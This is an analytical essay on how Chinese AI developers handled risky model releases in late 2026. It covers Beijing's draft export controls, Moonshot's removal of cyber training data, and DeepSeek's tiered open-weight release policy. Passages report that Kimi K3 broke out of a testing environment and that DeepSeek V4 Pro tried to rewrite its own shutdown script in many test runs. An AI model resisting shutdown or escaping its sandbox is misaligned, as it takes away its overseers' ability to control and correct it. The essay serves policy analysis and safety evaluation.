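The ministry's stated reasons for the rules are about safety, and are close to those an American safety researcher would give. It cites the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" (The Straits Times' translation) could get hold of attack tools, and says that AI must remain under human control. The same package would ban the export of techniques that make pathogens more dangerous. ChinaTalk accepts the security motive for the cyber entries but classes the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property.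 Beijing may see little difference between protecting intellectual property and protecting national security, since Xi said in 2020 that the first bears on the second.

The catalogue's history favours ChinaTalk's reading of the frontier entry. In recent years Beijing has used the catalogue for technologies in which China dominates production, such as rare-earth processing. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business.

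The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register any export of a listed technology before it happens, including exports already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is collecting data for its final decision.

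It is unclear whether publishing weights requires registration. Companies must register when they license technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. An MIT licence lets anyone in the world use the weights, so releasing them under one might count. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing.

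The registration rule also weakens SemiAnalysis's claim a little. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology falls within the listed categories. Some categories depend on how well a system finds software flaws, so complying may require a crude test of that ability, though the developer needn't publish the result. But none of the AI entries that Akin describes would make a company test whether its model can help someone create a pathogen, or whether it resists being switched off.

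### Pressure from Washington

American policy has limited what Chinese developers can build and given them a reason to publish it. Export controls keep the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China, while openness distinguishes Chinese companies from American ones that sell only access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, but a foreign business could see that it might suddenly lose access to an American model, while a Chinese model it had downloaded would keep working.

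China's draft export controls may weaken that advantage. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that Indian companies that build on DeepSeek or Qwen now face uncertainty over future releases. They can still keep the weights they have.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tightened its controls on AI chips and model parameters. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the administration of stretching the concept of national security. Twenty-one months later, the ministry proposed controls on Chinese model weights, with the same 10²⁶ threshold as the American rule. The analyst Lian Jye Su told KSAT that the draft could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. If so, a Chinese company that keeps its weights in China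 may be doing so because of a trade dispute rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

American companies have also accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports tighter controls on China, so it stands to benefit from the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its account records.

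Before Anthropic made its charge about Claude, DeepSeek's researchers said during the peer review of the R1 paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to *Nature*'s news coverage. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Their denial covers deliberate copying from OpenAI for one model, but not Anthropic's charge.

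A developer can acquire abilities through distillation without running the tests that the original developer ran on them. A company accused of distillation also has a reason to be vague about its training data, which may partly explain why DeepSeek is vague about its own. But the accusation wouldn't be a reason to withhold biological or cyber test scores, since those wouldn't reveal where the data came from.

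The US debate over sanctions after Kimi K3 gives developers another reason for silence. A Chinese company that published evidence that its model can break into networks would help those who want to punish it. Sanctions would be costly for a company like Zhipu, which sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times. The same threat could lead one company to weaken its model's hacking skills and another to publish the weights early, since no sanction can recall them.

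### Reading a decision that policy also favours

How much can a release reveal about a developer when officials may have influenced it? The likelihood ratio gives a rough answer. Take the earlier probabilities of a costly sacrifice, 0.40 for a sincere company and 0.10 for an indifferent one, and let the sacrifice be withholding a dangerous model's weights. Now let q be the probability that officials settle the matter by making every company withhold. The ratio becomes

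[q + (1 − q) × 0.40] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × 0.10]

With no official pressure, q is zero and the ratio is 4, as before. If q is one half, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and withholding raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to only 56%, instead of to 80%. Withholding is weaker evidence of sincerity in the second case because the company's rivals would probably have withheld too.

Publishing likewise becomes weaker evidence when officials favour it. In this example, publishing the dangerous model without official pressure would raise the probability that the company is indifferent from 50% to 60%. If there were an even chance that officials had settled the matter in favour of publishing, the probability would rise to only 54%. Withholding the weights despite such pressure would remain equally strong evidence of concern, because the probability of withholding would halve for both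 concerned and indifferent companies, leaving the ratio between them at 4.

Decisions against the official line are therefore the most informative, but that line was unclear in the second half of 2026. Xi praised open source in July, while reporters heard that export restrictions were under discussion. The ministry says it consulted major companies before it published the draft, so some of them knew what was coming, and decisions made before 16 October were not necessarily free of official influence. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights in August is better evidence of its own concern than a similar delay in November would have been, but officials may already have spoken to the company by August.

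The draft's content is a better guide to developers' motives than its date. It would ban tools for attacking networks, so a company that weakens its model's hacking skills may just be preparing to comply. It places no requirements on AI developers concerning biological weapons, and testing models for that risk brings in little money. If a Chinese developer held back a model because it could help someone make a pathogen, concern about the risk would explain the decision much better than the draft or the market would.

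## Judging removed capabilities, withheld weights and conditions for release

Between August and early December 2026, five Chinese developers held something back from a release or set conditions for releasing models. Zhipu delayed the release of its weights, Moonshot and Tencent weakened their models' hacking ability, Alibaba did not release the weights of its flagship model, and DeepSeek published rules for which of its models people may download. Some of the companies gave up much more than others by taking these steps, and four of the five steps became public only after Beijing proposed export restrictions on 16 October.

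### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August because the model was so good at hacking. Ding and Anderson report that before the release, Zhipu also reviewed the model's security and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. The warnings were probably the more useful part, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can look for the same flaws that Zhipu's partners found, and each flaw that software makers fix beforehand is one fewer for attackers to exploit.

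Two weeks isn't long for that. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, and Zhipu's partners had verified 2,436 flaws. Some makers may have heard from Zhipu earlier, but many users take months to install an update.

The delay also took Zhipu only a fortnight and some extra work, and it let the company advertise a model that sounded almost too powerful to publish, which appeals to customers for security software. Still, a company indifferent to the risk would have found it easier to publish straight away, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3 the month before.

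### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Besides attacking a simulated network, Ding and Anderson report, Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't go on to attack other companies' websites. Moonshot therefore had reason to be more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it removed dangerous cybersecurity material from that model's training data.

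This kind of filtering suits open weights better than most safeguards do. Someone who downloads the model can remove a refusal and expose the knowledge behind it, but they have to find knowledge the model never learned elsewhere. Colville notes that in September, Zhipu and Concordia AI had suggested filtering in a joint report as a way to keep powerful hacking tools from the users of open models.

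Removing the data had a modest effect. Moonshot's team said it lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points, but the finished model still scored 81 on the company's internal cybersecurity test, compared with 33 for its predecessor. If that drop was measured on the same test, K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5 without filtering, 57.5 points more than its predecessor, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Filtering looks more effective when measured by failures. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

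Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had improved the model's cyber skills anyway. That is plausible, because finding a flaw mostly means working out what a program really does, which good programmers also need to do. Filtering may work better for biology. Many steps towards a dangerous pathogen depend on specialised facts, and a developer could remove the papers containing them without making the model worse at writing software or summarising contracts.

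Filtering also doesn't stop a new owner from fine-tuning the model on hacking material, which is easy to find online, or connecting it to the web so it can look things up. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method could eliminate a model's risk.

Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on the firm's own cybersecurity tests and, unlike Qwen, refused no questions on safety grounds. Refusals would have deterred some careless or unskilled attackers, but Moonshot may have left them out because defenders ask many of the same questions.

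Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it hadn't advanced the most powerful AI hacking tools, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 still scored three points higher on a key benchmark. It also said it wanted to spread defensive capability "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". The argument about defence has some merit, but the comparison with Mythos 5 is much weaker because attackers can't download that model and run it without supervision. The relevant comparison for them is with the best open model they already had, which K3.1 Pro beat.

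Moonshot therefore deserves credit for giving up some of an ability that it was advertising to customers, measuring how much was left, and reporting the result. But that result was a large increase in hacking ability, and Moonshot deserves criticism for publishing the weights less than two weeks after it opened the hosted service.

### Tencent's and Alibaba's models

Much less is known about Tencent's Hy4. Ding and Anderson don't give a figure for the reduction in its cyber functions. Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer can remove a good deal of dangerous material and still have a capable hacking model, so the size of the reduction matters. Without that figure, Hy4 shows that Tencent made some effort to reduce the risk, but not how much capability it was willing to give up.

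Alibaba's motive looks more commercial. It released its flagship Qwen model without the weights, then released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, according to TechNode. The smaller model's name suggests it has 35 billion parameters, with three billion active at once. Alibaba already had a business reason to sell access to its largest models and give away small ones, and nobody has reported a safety reason for withholding the flagship's weights.

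Ding and Anderson also include Alibaba among the companies whose recent models have weaker offensive abilities. That makes it slightly less likely that Alibaba withheld the weights for safety reasons, since a company that has already weakened a model's hacking skills has less to fear from attackers who download it. Alibaba could have been worried about biological weapons or loss of control instead, but it hasn't linked its decision to either.

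### How DeepSeek decides what to publish

DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December as a 12-page summary in the transparency section of its website. The technology outlet Zhidongxi gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, arguing that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders examine models, keeps users' data under local control and gives defenders tools they can adapt. According to Exame (2026), it thinks the question is usually how and on what conditions to release a model, and seldom whether to release it.

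The policy applies to new models before release, so it doesn't affect the weights DeepSeek has already published. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the three levels as a classification of unreleased models. DeepSeek's procedure has five main steps:

1. DeepSeek tests the model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It measures what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough.
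2. It compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that other companies offer through controlled access. The comparison determines the model's level.
3. At L2 and L3, it carries out a red-line analysis, which assesses how close the model's remaining risk comes to a limit that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.
4. It estimates how severe and how likely each harm is and records the uncertainty. It also records what this release adds to existing risk and what it contributes to risk that builds up over several releases.
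5. It decides separately about the hosted service and the weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it won't go ahead with that release.

Separating ability from tendency is sensible because, as Liu explains, a model that can deceive people is different from one that can and does. But the distinction is less reassuring for released weights than for a hosted service, since someone who downloads the weights can change the model's tendencies through fine-tuning much more easily than the developer can take back its abilities.

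The levels work as follows:

| Level | The model's position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
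| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek must document internally, and the ethics committee's approval |

When a model fails, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to iFeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It can also limit the model to its website and API if the model passes the separate assessment for hosted use.

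Press accounts differ in ways that could mislead a reader. Zhidongxi opens by calling L1 to L3 three safety red lines, but the levels only describe how a model compares with other models and are not limits on risk. The Bulgarian site Actualno writes that DeepSeek "may" stop an L3 release that lacks a safety margin, whereas the Chinese outlets iFeng Tech and ITHome both write that DeepSeek must not publish the weights without that margin.

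The accounts also differ on which models DeepSeek must test without service filters. ITHome and Zhidongxi list the test as a condition for L2, whereas Liu and ChinaTechNews report that every model intended for open release must go through it in all four areas. The broader rule makes more sense, because people can run an L1 model without DeepSeek's filters just as easily as an L2 model.

In Concordia's recent evaluation of V4 Pro, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the hosted service's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the hosted service would have shown just the lower rate.

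Removing the service filters still leaves the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights. A serious attacker would remove those too, so the most useful test would include a fine-tuned version like the ones OpenAI made of gpt-oss. The condition reported for DeepSeek's policy covers the service filters, so a company could meet it without trying to undo the safety training.

### Who draws the red lines

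According to Actualno, DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on the judgement of frontier safety experts and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. For the categories, it refers to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* from Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Using outsiders' categories makes it harder for DeepSeek to leave out an awkward risk.

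The laboratory had applied an earlier version of that framework in its July 2025 tests. The framework used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as points at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. None of the models tested crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Yellow lines can warn a developer before a model reaches a red line, but much depends on judgement when the test results are unclear.

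DeepSeek, Concordia and the laboratory aren't fully independent of one another. DeepSeek paid Concordia for the V4 Pro evaluation, and the laboratory builds its own models. Concordia also helps to write the standard, and it has a reason to keep DeepSeek as a client. It still reported that DeepSeek's model resisted being switched off, so this conflict of interest evidently didn't prevent an embarrassing finding.

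An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy at DeepSeek. According to Liu, it has a chair, two deputies, and members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model's safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This protects the evaluation, but people responsible for building and selling the model still help make the final decision.

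DeepSeek's committee isn't necessarily a voluntary sacrifice either. Chinese rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, already require AI developers whose research involves sensitive ethical questions to set up a committee with at least seven members. But DeepSeek has given its committee the power to block open releases, which makes it more than a formality.

Some of the promised safeguards are weak. DeepSeek says its licence and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified, but the MIT licence it has normally used doesn't restrict what people do with a model. ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep using that licence. DeepSeek could add separate terms, but criminals would ignore them. The company also promises to monitor reports about published models and accept complaints, but it can't recall a model if someone reports a serious danger.

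The promise about model cards is more valuable. Each card must state which risks DeepSeek assessed and include a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision. DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2 included none of this, so the next card will make it easy to check whether the company follows its policy.

### A standard that moves

Because the levels depend on other companies' models, the same ability can face different conditions a few months apart. Consider a hypothetical cyber test, with invented scores, on which the best open model scores 40 and the best closed model 70. If *s* is the new model's score, *o* the best open score and *f* the best closed score, the rule is:

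- L1 if s < o
- L2 if o ≤ s < f
- L3 if s ≥ f

The table applies this rule to four models in turn.

| Hypothetical situation | Best open score | Best closed score | New model's score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek prepares its first model | 40 | 70 | 45 | L2 |
| It has published that model and prepares another | 45 | 70 | 44 | L1 |
| A rival has published a much stronger model | 68 | 70 | 67 | L1 |
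| American companies have improved their closed models | 68 | 90 | 75 | L2 |

DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis of the model that scores 45. Once published, that model becomes the best open one, so the next model, which scores 44, doesn't need the analysis. It would have needed one if DeepSeek had finished it first. The model that scores 75 would have been L3 before the closed models improved. It is now L2, although it is just as dangerous.

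A reasonable argument supports this approach. If attackers can already download a model that scores 45, another that scores 44 probably helps them very little. Withholding it would deprive honest users of a useful model without making anyone much safer. The same argument could justify publishing a model that scores 67 after a rival has published one that scores 68.

Judging releases by marginal risk works less well over many releases. Six releases that each raise the best open score by five points would take it from 40 to 70. Each addition looks small, but together they give the public everything the best closed model could do at the start. DeepSeek's requirement to record cumulative as well as marginal risk is meant to address this problem. The record will help only if DeepSeek compares each new model with a fixed earlier baseline and is prepared to stop even when the latest step is small.

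A single score can also make two models look more alike than they are. A model that scores 44 may be better at one crucial step of an attack than one that scores 45, or much cheaper to run. V4 Pro trailed more expensive models in the British tests, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it. A second open model can therefore add danger even if it scores lower.

The red-line analysis has to identify dangers that the comparison misses. Suppose the danger becomes unacceptable at 60. A careful analysis would stop DeepSeek from publishing a model at 65, even if the closed frontier were at 90. But if a rival has already published a model at 68, as in the table, DeepSeek's model at 67 is L1, and the reported procedure doesn't require a red-line analysis for L1 models. The general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk could still stop the release, if DeepSeek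 applies that rule seriously to L1 models.

Something close to this has already happened in cybersecurity. K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model on Artificial Analysis's tests when Moonshot published it, so DeepSeek could now treat any model that scores lower on them as L1 for cyberattacks. That includes models that score well above GLM-5.2, which had matched a model OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. Whatever the ethics committee thinks of Moonshot's decision to publish, it has relaxed the release conditions for DeepSeek.

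The comparison could lead DeepSeek to review its models more strictly when American companies restrict access to their strongest models out of caution. ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek will use leading closed models that are accessible through an API, which may exclude models offered only to selected organisations, such as Mythos Preview. Leaving out the strongest closed models lowers *f*, so DeepSeek's own models reach L3 sooner.

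The rule also becomes ambiguous if an open model overtakes the closed ones. If the best open model scores 72 and the best closed model scores 70, a new model that scores 71 meets the definitions of both L1 and L3. This could happen soon in cybersecurity, where Zhipu claimed a higher CyberGym score for GLM-5.3 than Mythos 5 had at launch. The cautious solution would be to assign a model the highest level it qualifies for.

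### American frameworks

American developers usually start by assessing what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability and added safeguards, even though rivals had comparable models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets these levels, OpenAI measured help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can't look harmless merely because it improves only slightly on earlier ones.

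Competition still affects American decisions. The same version of OpenAI's framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, said in its 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. That decision also depends on what other tools are available. Since February 2026, Anthropic has considered its competitors' actions before deciding whether to pause.

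DeepSeek's approach therefore differs from OpenAI's mainly in its order. DeepSeek first compares a model with its rivals, and the result determines whether it has to carry out a red-line analysis. OpenAI first decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level, and may then take rivals into account. OpenAI's order is safer because the company has to measure the danger however many competing models are on the market.

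Neither country's companies have solved the problem of vague limits. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. If DeepSeek's committee decided that an L3 model had a large enough margin, outsiders would see a summary and a list of reasons but might not be able to check the conclusion.

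Anthropic and OpenAI already publish more in their long system cards than DeepSeek has promised, though DeepSeek has promised considerably more than it used to publish. It will include results from external evaluations in its model cards, but the reported policy doesn't require an external evaluation before every high-risk release. OpenAI has done well on external testing, according to the Future of Life Institute, but its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. DeepSeek's committee includes management from the start, so management may seldom need to overrule it.

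American companies have recently given up more for caution than DeepSeek has. Liu reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. DeepSeek has published conditions but hasn't yet withheld a model under them, as Exame notes. Delaying a frontier model's training affects future products and revenue, while a rule about future models has no such effect until a model meets it.

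In February 2026, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard among developers or countries for when to release advanced models openly. They proposed levels of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. DeepSeek's L3 is close to this proposal because DeepSeek has to show that a margin exists before it publishes. L1 is further from the proposal, since a model can qualify largely because someone else has published a stronger one.

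### Before and after the October draft

The table puts the companies' steps in order, with the draft export restrictions in their place.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reported reason | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights and warns organisations about flaws | The model's strength at hacking | Two weeks |
| 16 October | *The commerce ministry publishes its draft* | | |
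| 23 October; weights in early November | Moonshot releases K3.1 Pro, trained without dangerous cyber data | To reduce misuse while spreading defensive tools | 9.5 points of cyber ability |
| November | Tencent releases Hy4 with reduced cyber functions | Its chief AI scientist expects models to become capable of real harm | An undisclosed amount of cyber ability |
| By November | Alibaba releases its flagship Qwen without weights | None reported | Wider use of its best model, though it can still sell access |
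| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its conditions | To manage risk and keep the benefits of openness | Nothing so far |

Only Zhipu clearly acted before the draft, though political signals from Beijing may still have influenced it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Xi's July speech contained four points on international AI development. The first supported openness, and the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The second point gave companies a political reason to be careful in August. But neither Xi's general remarks nor any published rule required Zhipu to contact the owners of flawed software.

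Moonshot probably made its decision before the draft too. The model came out only a week after the draft, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes longer than that to train. Moonshot must have chosen most of the training data well before 16 October, unless it removed the dangerous material only from a late stage of training. Officials had consulted major companies while preparing the draft, so Moonshot could have known what was coming. It could also have been reacting to the British and American tests of Kimi K3, which showed in July how poorly the model's safeguards worked.

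Tencent's step matches the draft much more closely. Tencent released its model with weaker hacking functions a few weeks after the ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools for serious cyberattacks. The company may well share its chief scientist's worries, but a company without those worries would also have had good reason to weaken these functions. Commercial motives easily explain Alibaba's decision to keep its weights private, which the draft did not require.

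DeepSeek's policy came 48 days after the draft and eight days after Concordia published its evaluation of V4 Pro. Actualno calls the policy a direct consequence of changing attitudes in China, and cites TC260's September framework, which warned that the most powerful models could get around safeguards and resist being switched off. That framework partly overlaps with DeepSeek's policy, so official concern probably influenced the policy. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the strongest general-purpose models, so DeepSeek may have had European customers or regulators in mind.

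Compliance can't explain all of it. The draft would let DeepSeek publish a world-leading model's weights under an automatic licence, while DeepSeek's own policy forbids this without a safety margin. The policy also covers biological risks and loss of control, which the draft doesn't require AI developers to test for. There was also no obvious official campaign against publishing powerful models at the time. On 27 November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised Moonshot for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights and called it the world's largest open model.

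Moonshot's data removal is the hardest act to explain by indifference. It reduced an ability that paying customers wanted, and Moonshot probably began it before the draft. Zhipu's warnings are harder to explain by indifference than its short delay, which also served as advertising. The removal and the warnings suggest that the people in charge had thought about attackers and were willing to give up a little to make attacks harder. They don't prove deep concern, since both companies soon published models that were very good at hacking.

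A company indifferent to catastrophic risk could have written most of DeepSeek's policy, because the policy would please officials, reassure foreign customers and provide a respectable reason to close a model once it was valuable enough to sell. Keeping an L3 model off Hugging Face while selling access through the API would fit either a commercial or a safety motive. The commercial motive would explain much less if DeepSeek also delayed the hosted service until it had dealt with the danger, or withheld a model that was dangerous in biology but had no special commercial value.
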